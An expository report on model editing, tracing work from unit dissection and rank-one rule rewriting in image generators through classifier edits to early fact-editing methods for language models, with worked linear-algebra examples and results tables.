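# Model editing, from rewriting image generators to changing facts in language models

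## What it means to edit a trained network

Model editing means changing a specific behaviour of a trained neural network by directly altering its weights or activations, without retraining it. A typical edit makes a language model complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome" instead of "Paris", while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers began with image generators, where an edit might put hats on horses, and then moved to language models. There, most edits concern single facts, and the practice is often called knowledge editing.

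### Weights and activations

A neural network is a long calculation on vectors (lists of numbers), carried out in stages called layers. A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix (a rectangular table of numbers), applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative number with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers in the matrices are the network's weights, or parameters. Training sets them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly until the outputs fit a large set of examples. After training, the weights are the same for every input, while the activations, which are the vectors passed between layers, change with the input.

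An edit can target a network's weights or its activations. A weight edit changes the stored parameters, so it affects every later run of the network. An activation edit changes an intermediate value during a run without changing the weights. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) sorts methods that work inside a model into the same two families. The most common activation edit replaces the activation *h* at some layer with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a fixed "steering vector" for the desired behaviour and α sets the strength. The effect lasts only while the vector is being added, whereas a weight edit is saved in the model file. The distinction is not deep, since *Steer2Edit* (2026) presents a method that converts steering vectors into weight edits.

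David Bau's work on image generators opened this line of research. In a blog post, *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau (2020) likened his earlier tool, which changed one picture at a time, to editing the fields of a single database record. He said changing the network's weights was more like editing the logic of the program.

### Image generators and language models

The image generators in this report are generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces pictures, and a second network that learns to classify pictures as real or generated. Training sets the two against each other. After training, the generator works alone, turning a random vector into a picture through a sequence of layers. Each new random vector yields a new picture. The activations in between form a stack of small grids called units, each covering the whole picture area. *GAN Dissection*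 (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) found units in a generator of church scenes whose activity matched the places where trees appeared. Forcing those units to zero, which is an activation edit, removed the trees but left the buildings.

Language models such as GPT have a different design, the transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary that, according to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 entries. The model looks up a vector for each token in the text, and this vector becomes the starting point of a running state at that token's position. Each layer then computes two further vectors and adds them to the state, one from its attention part and one from its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer). For the token at position *i*, layer *l* does this:

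*h*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = *h*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + *a*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + *m*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

where *h* is the running state, *a* the attention contribution and *m* the MLP contribution. After the last layer, the model uses the state at the final position to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Attention carries information between positions. In GPT-style models, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. The MLP layer processes each position separately. One matrix expands the position's state into a much longer vector, a nonlinear function transforms that vector, and a second matrix returns it to the original size. By Barolo's count, about two-thirds of a model's parameters are in these MLP layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes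 and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve factual knowledge.

The additive design is convenient for editing because a change to one MLP layer's output is added to the sum and leaves the contributions of earlier layers intact. Later layers start from a different state, though, so a small change can have effects well beyond the edited layer.

To edit a fact, researchers usually write it as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) turn the subject and relation into a prompt, "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and check whether the model predicts the object. An edit keeps the subject and relation but substitutes a new object. This notion of a fact is narrow because the triple leaves out what follows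 from it, such as that the Space Needle is in Washington State, or that a visitor from Portland should drive north.

### A matrix as a memory

Many of the weight edits in this history rest on an idea from 1972, when Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each showed that a matrix can serve as a memory. Such a matrix, called a linear associative memory, stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key and a value. Multiplying the matrix by a key should return its value.

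To store a pair, take the value *v* as a column and the key *k* as a row, and multiply them. The result, *vk*ᵀ, is a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*-th number of *v* times the *j*-th number of *k*. To store several pairs, add up their matrices:

*W* = *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + *v*₃*k*₃ᵀ + …

Now multiply *W* by the first key:

*Wk*₁ = *v*₁(*k*₁ᵀ*k*₁) + *v*₂(*k*₂ᵀ*k*₁) + *v*₃(*k*₃ᵀ*k*₁) + …

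Each bracket is the inner product of two keys, a single number found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. If the keys all have length one, the first bracket equals 1. If they are also orthogonal (at right angles to one another), every other bracket equals 0, so the memory returns exactly *v*₁.

Take two orthogonal keys of length one, *k*₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and *k*₂ = (0.8, −0.6), with the values *v*₁ = (2, 1) and *v*₂ = (0, 3). Multiplying each value, as a column, by its key, as a row, and adding the results gives a matrix with the rows (1.2, 1.6) and (3, −1). Multiplying this matrix by *k*₁ gives (2, 1), and multiplying it by *k*₂ gives (0, 3). Now suppose we want to change the first value to (5, 1). The new value differs from the old by (3, 0), so we multiply that difference by *k*₁ in the same way and add the result to the matrix, whose rows become (3, 4) and (3, −1).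 Multiplying by *k*₁ now gives (5, 1), and multiplying by *k*₂ still gives (0, 3). Adding the product of one column and one row is called a rank-one update, and in this ideal case it changes one stored value without affecting the other.

The first pair's old value had no cell of its own in that matrix. Both pairs contributed to the bottom row, and the top row seemed to belong to the first pair only because *v*₂ happens to begin with a zero. In a linear associative memory, each entry is a direction, and you need its key to find it.

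*Correlation Matrix Memories* (Kohonen, 1972) treated the scheme as a general model of storage and showed in computer simulations that a fragment of a stored pattern could retrieve the whole pattern. *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory* (Anderson, 1972) arrived at the same sum of products from biology. In Anderson's model, one group of neurons projects to another, and each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities of the two neurons it joins. The connections together store whole patterns, although each one changes using only information from those two neurons.

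Both papers also describe recall with keys that are not orthogonal. The brackets no longer vanish, so each recalled value includes a portion of the others, which Kohonen called crosstalk. If the second key in the example had been (1, 0), its inner product with the first would have been 0.6, and asking for *v*₁ would have returned *v*₁ plus 0.6 times *v*₂. A matrix with *N* columns also has room for only *N* orthogonal keys. Kohonen (1973) showed that recall can still be perfect as long as no key is a linear combination of the others. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived a rule for overwriting one entry when the keys overlap.

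The link to transformers runs through the MLP layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that its two matrices have almost the same form as an artificial memory in which every hidden unit is one cell. They conjectured that each cell's key matches some pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow. Meng and colleagues took the second matrix as a whole to be a linear associative memory, with the long vector in the middle of the layer as the key. On that view a fact need not belong to any particular unit. (Attention has "keys" and "values" too, but these are unrelated.)

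Any matrix can be described as an associative memory, so describing a trained layer this way does not by itself show anything about neural networks. The weights came from gradient descent, without anyone choosing which pairs to store. Experiments are needed to show whether the layer's keys represent anything recognisable, such as a horse's head or the Space Needle, and whether rewriting one entry has a sensible effect.

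### What counts as a successful edit

The Eiffel Tower example comes from the web page on which Meng and colleagues explain their work, and it is enough to illustrate the demands that researchers make of an edit:

- **Efficacy:** the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Asked to complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", it answers "Rome".
- **Generalization:** the new answer carries over to other wordings and other uses of the fact. Asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, the model gives directions to Rome.
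- **Specificity:** other facts and abilities stay as they were. The Louvre is still in Paris.

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) calls the same demands reliability, generalizability and locality. Its definition of generalizability is narrower, covering only inputs that mean the same as the original prompt. An editor could meet that definition and still get the route from Berlin to the tower wrong, because a request for the route is not a paraphrase of a statement about where the tower stands.

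An editor can meet some of these demands by failing another. A model that answers "Rome" to every question about a landmark has perfect efficacy and handles paraphrases well, but it has no specificity. If the model instead produces "Rome" only after the exact sentence used in the edit, it is highly specific but has learned little beyond that sentence and fails on paraphrases. Both models have high efficacy, so an editor's score is weak evidence of success unless it also covers paraphrases and specificity.

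### Why edit instead of retraining

Large language models train on trillions of tokens over hundreds of days, and their knowledge of the world stops at the date when data collection ended. Barolo gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025 with a cutoff of September 30, 2024, more than ten months earlier. Retraining a model to correct one fact would be absurd. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) argues that a single mistake by a deployed model can have serious consequences, so its owners need a way to correct it quickly without affecting the model's behaviour on other inputs.

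One alternative to editing that takes little compute is fine-tuning, which means further training by gradient descent on a few new examples. Its weakness is that it can change so many weights. Bau and colleagues found that a fine-tuned image generator soon reproduces the new examples without learning a general rule. Another option is to put the correct information in the prompt. Barez and colleagues report that prompting often outperforms methods that intervene inside the model, although instructions can lose their effect in long conversations and the model itself stays unchanged. They also consider steering vectors more effective, for now, than knowledge editing. Knowledge editing can also be used to insert false facts.

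Besides its practical uses, editing is a way to test a theory of how a network works. If the theory correctly describes where and how a model stores a fact, researchers should be able to use it to change that fact. Meng and colleagues say they designed their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), for this purpose. It changes one fact at a time, and they did not intend it as a practical method for large-scale training.

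Someone who only needs a corrected model can accept an edit that works for reasons nobody understands. Testing a theory of where the model stores a fact requires more, because a successful edit supports the theory only if edits in the wrong place fail. If editing a quite different layer works equally well, success at the predicted layer is little evidence of where the fact was stored.

### Three assumptions

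Editors of this kind depend on a chain of assumptions. The first is that a fact or rule is stored in a specific part of the network, such as a set of units, a layer or an entry in a matrix. The tree units in the church generator suggested this, and for GPT the main evidence came from causal tracing, which corrupts the model's input and then restores single internal states to see which ones recover the right answer. But Barez and colleagues caution that transformers can hold the same information in many components, so a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

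The second assumption is that finding where a network stores a fact shows where to edit it. This is a separate claim, because a layer may be essential to recalling a fact and still be a poor place to change it, for instance if other parts of the network compensate for the change.

The third is that changing the entry there changes what the model knows, not just what it says in response to certain prompts. Meng and colleagues treated generalization and specificity together as the sign of knowledge. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) doubts that existing tests can establish this. It asks what guarantees that an edit works through the meaning of a fact rather than through some unknown shortcut, like those that adversarial attacks exploit.

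## Rewriting rules in image generators, 2018 to 2020

The tree units in the church generator were an early sign that a network might keep a behaviour in one identifiable part. Bau and colleagues found such units in 2018 in two stages. In the first, which they named dissection, they looked for units whose activity matched an object in the finished picture. In the second, intervention, they forced those units off or on to see whether the object disappeared or appeared.

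### Matching units to objects

The generators were Progressive GANs, trained separately on churches, kitchens, bedrooms and other scenes. Their middle layers have 512 units each, and a unit's grid is much coarser than the picture: 8 by 8 cells at the fourth layer, for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. To label a unit, Bau and colleagues enlarged its grid to the size of the picture and marked every place where its activity exceeded a threshold. A segmenter, a separate network that assigns each pixel to a kind of object, marked the trees, tables or doors in the same picture. The label went to the object with the highest overlap score:

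overlap score = area with both marks ÷ area with at least one mark

A perfect match scores 1. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables over 1,000 pictures, which is high for this measure. The tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint, so the unit corresponded to more than one pattern of pixels. But 31 of the 512 units in that layer matched tables or parts of tables, so it would have been misleading to call any one of them "the table unit". Similarly, 65 units in one layer of a living-room generator matched sofas.

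What a unit matched also depended on its layer. In the living-room generator, almost no units in the first layer matched any object, many in layers 4 to 7 did, and units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched edges, colours and materials.

### Switching units off and on

A unit can match trees without doing anything to produce them. To test for a causal role, Bau and colleagues ran the generator twice from the same random vector, once with a set of units forced to a high value and once with the set forced to zero. The average causal effect of the set on an object is

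δ = E[*s*(*x*ₒₙ)] − E[*s*(*x*ₒ𝒻𝒻)]

where *s* records whether the segmenter finds the object at a given place, and E is the average over many pictures and places. There are far too many sets of 20 units among 512 to try them all. So they gave every unit a strength between 0 and 1, used gradient descent to find the strengths with the largest effect, and kept the top 20 units.

In pictures of conference rooms, zeroing 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely vanished. Windows were just as hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues guessed that a generator can leave out only what is sometimes missing from its training pictures, and conference rooms almost always have chairs.

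The best-controlled result came from switching off units that were active where pictures had visible flaws. A person needed about ten minutes to pick out 20 of them. Zeroing those 20 reduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were switched off.

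In a later version of the work, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) zeroed the 20 units that best matched trees and measured the effect on 10,000 church pictures. The area of trees fell by 53.3%, so nearly half of it remained without those units. Where trees vanished, walls and windows appeared in their place, as though the generator had computed parts of the building that the trees would have hidden. The team also found a unit in a kitchen generator whose activity predicted large windows with 78.2% accuracy. The generator often drew large windows while that unit was inactive, so other units could presumably produce them too.

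The next project grew out of an experiment in which Bau and colleagues switched units on. When they forced 20 door units on at one spot on a church, a door appeared there, in a size and style that suited the building. The same change in the sky or on a tree almost never produced a door. They traced the change through later layers. It grew up to layer 12 in both cases, but had less effect on the final layers when the spot was in the sky or among trees. They could not explain how the later layers suppressed it.

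### The lamp unit

A later example, from a different generator, involved only one unit. In *Local Relighting of Real Scenes*, Cui, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) wanted to switch lamps on and off in photographs, and they needed pairs of pictures that differed only in the lighting. They took these pairs from a StyleGAN2 bedroom generator with 5,120 channels, each a number that controls one unit across the whole picture.

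They generated 12 bedrooms, chose one in which a lamp lit the wall, and marked the patch of reflected light by hand. They then set each channel to zero in turn and ranked the channels by the total change in the patch's pixels. The top-ranked channel also controlled lamps in other bedrooms. Raising its value brightened the lamps realistically, but making it negative often left a dark patch over the lamp. The other high-ranking channels affected related things, such as the size of the lampshade or the angle of the light.

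Bau has used the lamp example in talks to argue for editing. As Marks (2023) retells it in *Turning off lights with model editing*, Bau's group could not get text-prompted generators to produce an ordinary bedroom with unlit lamps, but setting one neuron in the bedroom generator worked. Marks tried three prompts on DALL-E 2, a text-prompted generator, and got one borderline success, in which the whole room was dark. The comparison is loose because the bedroom generator is a different model and takes no text.

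Marks also notes that switching the lamp off through this unit left some light reflected from the wall, that about 20 other neurons governed subtler lighting effects, and that no neuron controlled just one of two lamps. Cui and colleagues, however, brightened one lamp of a pair by changing the channel only in the region around that lamp. As far as Marks knew, no one had tried fine-tuning instead.

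### From editing a picture to editing a rule

All of these are activation edits, which change which objects appear. The missing doors in the sky instead involved a regularity linking an object to its surroundings. Bau told MIT News, in *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art* (2020), that this regularity was "like an 'if' statement in a program", and he looked for where the network stored such rules. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, by Bau and colleagues, aimed to change the rule so that every picture the generator made afterwards would follow the new one.

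They began with a few pictures that a user had altered by hand. If *G*(*z*; θ) is the picture that the generator makes from the random vector *z* with weights θ, the new weights should reproduce the altered pictures for the chosen vectors and the old pictures for all others. As a formula:

θ₁ = arg min [ *L*ₛₘₒₒₜₕ(θ) + λ*L*_constraint(θ) ]

The first term measures how much the generator's pictures change on average, the second measures how far its pictures are from the user's examples, and λ sets the balance between them. Minimizing this sum over all the weights is ordinary fine-tuning, which has the weakness already described.

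Bau and colleagues changed the problem by altering the weights of only one layer and comparing that layer's outputs instead of finished pictures. Because even one layer has many weights, they also restricted the edit to a particular direction, which they derived by treating the layer as a linear associative memory.

### One layer as a memory

The layers of these generators are convolutional, so they apply the same weights at every cell of the grid. A layer might have 512 input units, 256 output units and weights that cover a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. At each cell, the 512 input activations form a key. Multiplying the key by the weights gives 256 activations for each of the nine cells in its neighbourhood, and these 2,304 numbers form the value. The layer then adds up the overlapping values from all cells. The weights can therefore be written as a matrix with 2,304 rows and 512 columns without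 changing the calculation.

The description is useful because the keys have recognizable meanings. When Bau and colleagues took the key from one place in a church picture and searched other pictures for similar keys, they found the same kind of place. With the rest of the grid set to zero, a single value produced a small piece of the scene. A rule such as "a tower ends in a pointed top" could then be one entry, with the context as its key and the shape to draw as its value.

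### The constrained least-squares problem

When the keys outnumber the columns, the best a matrix can generally do is keep the errors small. Put all the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix *K*, and their values as the columns of *V*. The derivation rests on the assumption that training has left the layer with the weights *W*₀ that minimize the total squared error, ‖*V* − *WK*‖². Setting the derivative to zero shows that such weights satisfy

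*W*₀*KK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ

Now a user wants the key *k*∗ to return a new value *v*∗. The edited weights *W*₁ should still minimize the same error, but among those matrices for which *W*₁*k*∗ = *v*∗ exactly. This is a constrained least-squares problem. The standard method (Lagrange multipliers) adds one term for the constraint:

*W*₁*KK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*∗ᵀ

Here Λ is a column of unknown numbers, one for each row of the weights. Subtract the first equation from the second, and *VK*ᵀ cancels. Writing *C* for *KK*ᵀ leaves (*W*₁ − *W*₀)*C* = Λ*k*∗ᵀ, and multiplying both sides on the right by the inverse of *C* gives

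*W*₁ = *W*₀ + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ

This is a rank-one update. The stored values have dropped out of it, so nobody needs to know what else the layer holds. It takes only *C*, which summarizes how the keys vary and overlap, and which needs computing just once for each model. The direction *d* = *C*⁻¹*k*∗ depends on the key being rewritten and not on the new value, which affects only Λ. On the project's web page, Bau and colleagues describe each rule as a line of memory that a user can rewrite freely. For a purely linear layer, the constraint also fixes Λ:

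Λ = (*v*∗ − *W*₀*k*∗) ÷ (*d*ᵀ*k*∗)

A small example shows what *C*⁻¹ contributes. Let the keys be (1, 0) and (1, 1), with values 3 and 5. The memory is then the single row *W*₀ = (3, 2), because its dot products with the two keys are 3 and 5. Suppose we want to change the second value to 9.

Adding a multiple of the second key, as with the orthogonal keys in the previous section, also changes the first key's value here because the two keys overlap. Adding 2 × (1, 1) gives (5, 4), which returns 9 for the second key but 5 for the first, whose value should have stayed at 3.

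In the formula, *C* has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the inverse by (1, 1) gives *d* = (0, 1), which is at right angles to the first key. The second value must rise by 4 and *d*ᵀ*k*∗ is 1, so Λ is 4 and *W*₁ = (3, 6). The second key now returns 9, and the first still returns 3.

If we add a third key, (0, 1), with the value 2, the original memory (3, 2) still returns the correct value for every key. But *C* now has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the direction becomes (1/3, 1/3), which is the direction of the second key. Setting the second value to 9 gives *W*₁ = (5, 4), which changes the first value from 3 to 5 and the third from 2 to 4. With three keys in two dimensions, no direction is at right angles to both the first and third keys. The formula minimizes the total squared error. Keeping the first value at 3 would have moved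 the third from 2 to 6 and doubled that error.

A real layer is in this second situation because every cell of every picture supplies a key and there are only 512 columns. The formula therefore minimizes average interference but does not guarantee that any given rule is safe.

### Nonlinear layers, and the interface

In practice a layer also has biases, normalization and other nonlinear steps after the multiplication, so the formula for Λ no longer holds. Bau and colleagues kept the direction *d* and searched for Λ by gradient descent:

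Λ₁ = arg min ‖*v*∗ − *f*(*k*∗; *W*₀ + Λ*d*ᵀ)‖

where *f* is the whole layer, nonlinear steps included. (Meng and colleagues could later use the closed form in GPT, where they edited a matrix with no such steps after it.) An object that covers many cells involves many keys, each with its own direction, and the edit may then combine several of them. In the main experiments, they adjusted the layer's weights for 2,001 steps and, every ten steps, projected the accumulated change back onto the permitted directions.

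A user never has to deal with any of these vectors. The interface has three steps, which Bau and colleagues named copy, paste and context. To put hats on horses:

- **Copy:** the user paints over a hat on a rider's head. The layer's output there becomes the new value.
- **Paste:** the user places the hat on a horse's head in another picture. The layer's input at that spot becomes the key.
- **Context:** the user marks the heads of a few more horses, which determines the direction of the update.

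The context step controls generalization. The program compares the marked places with the overall key statistics and keeps the direction that best captures what is distinctive about those places. For the hats, four marked heads gave one direction. An edit took about eight seconds on one graphics card. After the hat edit, horses of various shapes and poses had hats. Neither the training photographs nor the original generator's pictures included horses with hats, so the edit had not just made a rare kind of picture more common.

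### How well the edits worked

Bau and colleagues measured the effects of edits to StyleGAN2 generators of churches and faces, using 10,000 pictures for each edit. One edit replaced domes with spires, another replaced domes with trees, and a third gave faces open-mouthed smiles. They used a segmenter to count the dome pixels that had become the intended object, and a classifier to count smiling faces. To measure specificity, or how little an edit changed the rest of the picture, they compared the areas outside the domes or mouths before and after the edit. They used LPIPS, a score of visible difference where 0 means no change.

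| | Rewriting | One layer, direction free | Fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domes to spires | 92.0% | 80.7% | 41.2% |
| Change elsewhere | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Domes to trees | 48.7% | 41.3% | 10.2% |
| Change elsewhere | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Smiling faces | 84.4% | 90.9% | 85.8% |
| Change elsewhere | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The middle column separates the effects of two parts of the method. For domes, most of the gain over fine-tuning came from working on one layer and its outputs. Fixing the direction added about 11 points for spires and 7 for trees, but its main effect was to reduce unwanted change in the rest of the picture by more than 90%. The memory theory therefore helped mainly by making edits more specific, which fits a derivation designed to limit interference.

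The spire edit, however, used ten directions, while the tree edit used one. The most impressive figure in the table therefore comes from a looser version of the idea that one rule corresponds to one line of memory. The strict, rank-one version changed slightly less than half of the dome pixels.

Smiles were the weakest case. The unedited generator already produced smiling faces 78.4% of the time, and rewriting added only 6 points. Every baseline other than the method's own variants added more. The highest rate, 94.8%, came from a program that copied the mouth from the example and pasted it onto each face. But raters found the rewritten faces more realistic than fine-tuned ones, picking the fine-tuned face in only 8.7% of comparisons. For spires, they picked the fine-tuned image 27.1% of the time, but they also preferred the unedited church to the rewritten one in 63.8% of pairs, so the edit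 made the churches look somewhat less realistic. Bau and colleagues did not ask raters about the trees growing out of churches, which were not meant to look real.

A test on watermarks compared the new method, a rank-one update, with switching off units. The church generator had learned from stock photographs to print faint text across some pictures. Among 1,000 pictures, 64 had visible text in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off the 30 units most closely associated with the text cleared the middle but left 6 marks at the bottom. Switching off 60 units still left 4 and distorted other parts of the picture. The rank-one update removed all the visible text with little other change. Its target was a single picture that the 30-unit method had cleaned, so the weight edit generalized better than the activation edit that supplied its example.

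The last experiment changed a relation between two distant objects. In a Progressive GAN trained on kitchens, adding a window to a wall also brightens the reflections on a shiny table. Bau and colleagues generated 15 scenes with and without windows, marked the reflections, and optimized a rank-one change to swap the bright reflections with the dim ones. Afterwards, adding a window dimmed the reflections. It is striking that changing a single direction in one layer was enough to reverse this relation, but the evidence is a set of example pictures, with no success rate. Bau and colleagues also found the direction by optimization, not from the formula for *d*, and they tried every layer before choosing layer 6, where the change fitted best. The experiment therefore shows that such a direction exists, but not that the theory could have predicted where to find it.

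### What the method took for granted

People made the most important decisions, with the user choosing which object to copy, where to paste it and which places counted as the same context. If the user marks four horses' heads, the method does not have to identify "horse's head" as the right category. Choosing which layer to edit also took judgement. Bau and colleagues rendered small patches of features in isolation and checked whether they resembled patches of ordinary pictures. On that basis, they recommended editing layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and layer 4 onwards in Progressive GANs.

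People and other networks evaluated the results. A dome pixel counted as a spire if the segmenter classified it as a building, and a face counted as smiling if the classifier labeled it as smiling. For hats on horses, the evidence was that the pictures looked right. Judging by appearance is reasonable for pictures, because anybody can see whether a horse has a hat on, but these tests revealed little about how the edit worked inside the network.

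The derivation also assumes that gradient descent leaves a layer close to the least-squares optimum. The experiments test this only indirectly, through the success of the edits. None of the baselines edited the same layer in a deliberately wrong direction, such as *k*∗ without the correction by *C*⁻¹, so the gain in specificity could come partly from the small size of the permitted change and not only from its direction.

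MIT News reported that some changes to the rules failed altogether. In his slides for a talk on the work, *Rewriting Generative Networks*, Bau listed the door in the sky as "a difficult case". He wrote in a blog post about the paper that most ideas for this kind of editing do not work.

### Changing shapes

In a follow-up, *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022) tested how much the restriction to a few directions was needed. A user dragged points on up to ten generated pictures, for instance to stretch a cat's ears into a rabbit's, and the method then changed the generator so that all its cats had such ears. The 2020 method, included as a baseline, failed to change the shapes even with 50 directions, because its objective suited copying and pasting rather than warping.

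Wang and colleagues' own method updated one layer with a change of rank 50. The generator uses one random vector for an animal's shape and another for its colour and texture, so to prevent overfitting they generated each warped cat with many different coats. With these extra examples, updating all the weights worked as well as the rank-50 update or better. The error in the edited outlines for cats was 4.49 when all weights were updated and 5.07 with the rank-50 update, and updating all the weights also gave the lower error for horses and houses. They concluded that sufficiently varied examples remove the need to restrict the update, and kept the rank-50 version mainly because it takes about a hundredth of the storage. Fine-tuning may therefore have failed in the 2020 results because it had too few examples, rather than because a rule has to be rewritten in the one place where the network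 stores it.

Some edits failed. When the user warped only the left ear in every example, the edited model could not reproduce the change. When Wang and colleagues hid the right half of each picture during training, both ears changed shape, although no example had included a right ear. The generator evidently used a shared mechanism for the two ears, which made it difficult to edit one without the other. Attempts to reshape windows into hourglasses affected only a few windows, and a star added to each cat's forehead came out blurred.

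By then researchers were already applying the idea outside image generators, and from 2023 they would also edit diffusion models, which produce pictures from text. At the end of the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues had predicted that people would increasingly want to rewrite the rules in two other kinds of model, citing WaveNet, which generates audio, and GPT-3, a language model then two months old.

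## First edits to classifiers and language models, 2020 to 2022

Researchers were editing language models before anyone applied the rank-one rewrite to GPT. Most used methods unrelated to image generators, such as restricted fine-tuning or training a second network to make the edits. Researchers first extended the rank-one rewrite from image generators to image classifiers, which label pictures.

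### Rewriting an image classifier

A classifier that recognises cars may fail on a car with wooden wheels. The usual remedy is to collect pictures of such cars and train on them. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras, Bau and colleagues instead changed one layer so that it would respond to a wooden wheel as it does to an ordinary one.

Each edit starts from a pair of pictures, such as a car and a copy of it with wooden wheels. A mask marks the wheels. The layer's inputs at the marked places in the altered copy become the keys, and its outputs at the same places in the original become the values. The rank-one update from the previous section then makes the layer return the original wheels' values for the wooden wheels' keys. The procedure never uses the label "car", so it should also help the classifier recognize scooters and trucks with wooden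 wheels.

In one test, Santurkar and colleagues took a single picture of a police van, pasted snow texture over the road, and edited a network called VGG16 to treat the snow as road. They then tested the network on real photographs of vehicles on snow from seven other categories, such as fire trucks and school buses, with about 20 photographs in most categories. The edit reduced the error rate across several categories, while fine-tuning on the same picture did not help. Accuracy on 246 ordinary test pictures containing snow fell only slightly, from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three pictures.

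Another test used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. Taping a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to a household object can make CLIP classify the object as an iPod. An edit that mapped the word to a blank patch removed every such error in photographs of six objects. The edit worked even when the only example was a picture of a can opener with "iPod" typed over it. Fine-tuning several layers also corrected many of the errors, but the model then associated the word with teapots, the category in the training example, and became less accurate on pictures of real iPods.

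Because these test sets were small, Santurkar and colleagues also generated a large one. One program found a concept such as "road" or "wheel" in existing pictures, and another repainted it in a style such as snow, wood or graffiti. With three examples from one category, editing often reduced the errors in other categories by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the category the examples came from, but in other categories it usually caused more errors than it fixed. For both methods, the researchers considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25%.

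Removing the rank-one restriction made the edits much less effective, probably because the update overfitted the few examples. Wang and colleagues later found that the restriction stops mattering once the examples are varied enough, which is compatible with this explanation. Edits worked better without the mask, when the layer had to reproduce its old output over the whole picture, perhaps because the unchanged regions helped preserve its other associations.

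In the large test, Santurkar and colleagues tried several layers and kept the one that did best on a validation set, usually a later layer. The results are good evidence that a rank-one edit can generalize across categories, but the researchers did not predict which layer to edit.

### Predicting the best layer

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to make that prediction for classifiers. Many of their networks contained a Trojan, a hidden flaw planted during training. To plant it, they added a logo to a small share of the training pictures and gave them all the same false label, so the trained network assigned almost any picture with the logo to that category. The edit takes its key from a picture with the logo and its value from the same picture without it.

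To choose which layer to edit, Yang and colleagues used integrated gradients, which attributes a change in the output to individual activations. The method gradually blends the corrupted picture into the clean one and measures how sensitive the output is to each activation at each step. An activation's share of the change in the output is the average of these sensitivities multiplied by the total change in the activation. The shares in any layer add up to the same total, so layers can be compared. But a rank-one edit can act only along the direction *C*⁻¹*k*∗, so they weighted the shares by that direction and edited the layer with the highest score. They recalculated the scores after each round of editing.

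On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, the logo fooled the original network 99.94% of the time. Given one clean picture, fine-tuning reduced this rate to 73.07%, a rank-one edit to the last layer reduced it to 2.57%, and an edit guided by attribution reduced it to 1.34%. Most of the improvement came from the type of edit rather than the choice of layer. The choice of layer mattered more for a different logo on ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, where the rate was 15.24% after editing the last layer and 6.15% with attribution.

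Yang and colleagues also edited every layer separately to find the best one to edit. The score identified that layer in 80% of cases for two kinds of network, with five networks of each kind, and in one of two networks of a third kind. The sample is small, but the comparison directly tests whether localization can guide editing. However, the score was designed to predict where an edit would have the most effect, which may not be where the network stores the association.

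### Fine-tuning with a limit

Changing facts in language models raised the same problem of limiting damage. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) worked mainly with BERT, a transformer that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. They took known facts in subject-relation-object form and replaced the object, for example changing the Della Pia Glacier's location from Antarctica to Asia. They tested each change with a question worded differently from the training examples.

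Before the changes, the fine-tuned BERT answered 50.5% of all questions correctly. Fine-tuning its last block (one attention part and one MLP layer) on 32 changed facts gave 82.5% accuracy on those facts but only 1.12% on all the others.

Ideally, the training would require accuracy on every other fact to stay the same, but checking this at each step is expensive. Zhu and colleagues required the weights to stay close to their old values instead:

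minimize the loss on the changed facts, subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖∞ ≤ δ

Here θ₀ is the original weights, and the condition means that no single weight may move by more than δ. If δ is too small, the model does not learn the new facts, and if it is too large, the model forgets the old ones. With the best δ, accuracy was 77.84% on the changed facts and 43.40% on the others. This is a large improvement for such a simple rule, but a seven-point loss on the other facts from 32 edits is still considerable. The 2023 survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* also lists poor specificity as the main drawback of this approach.

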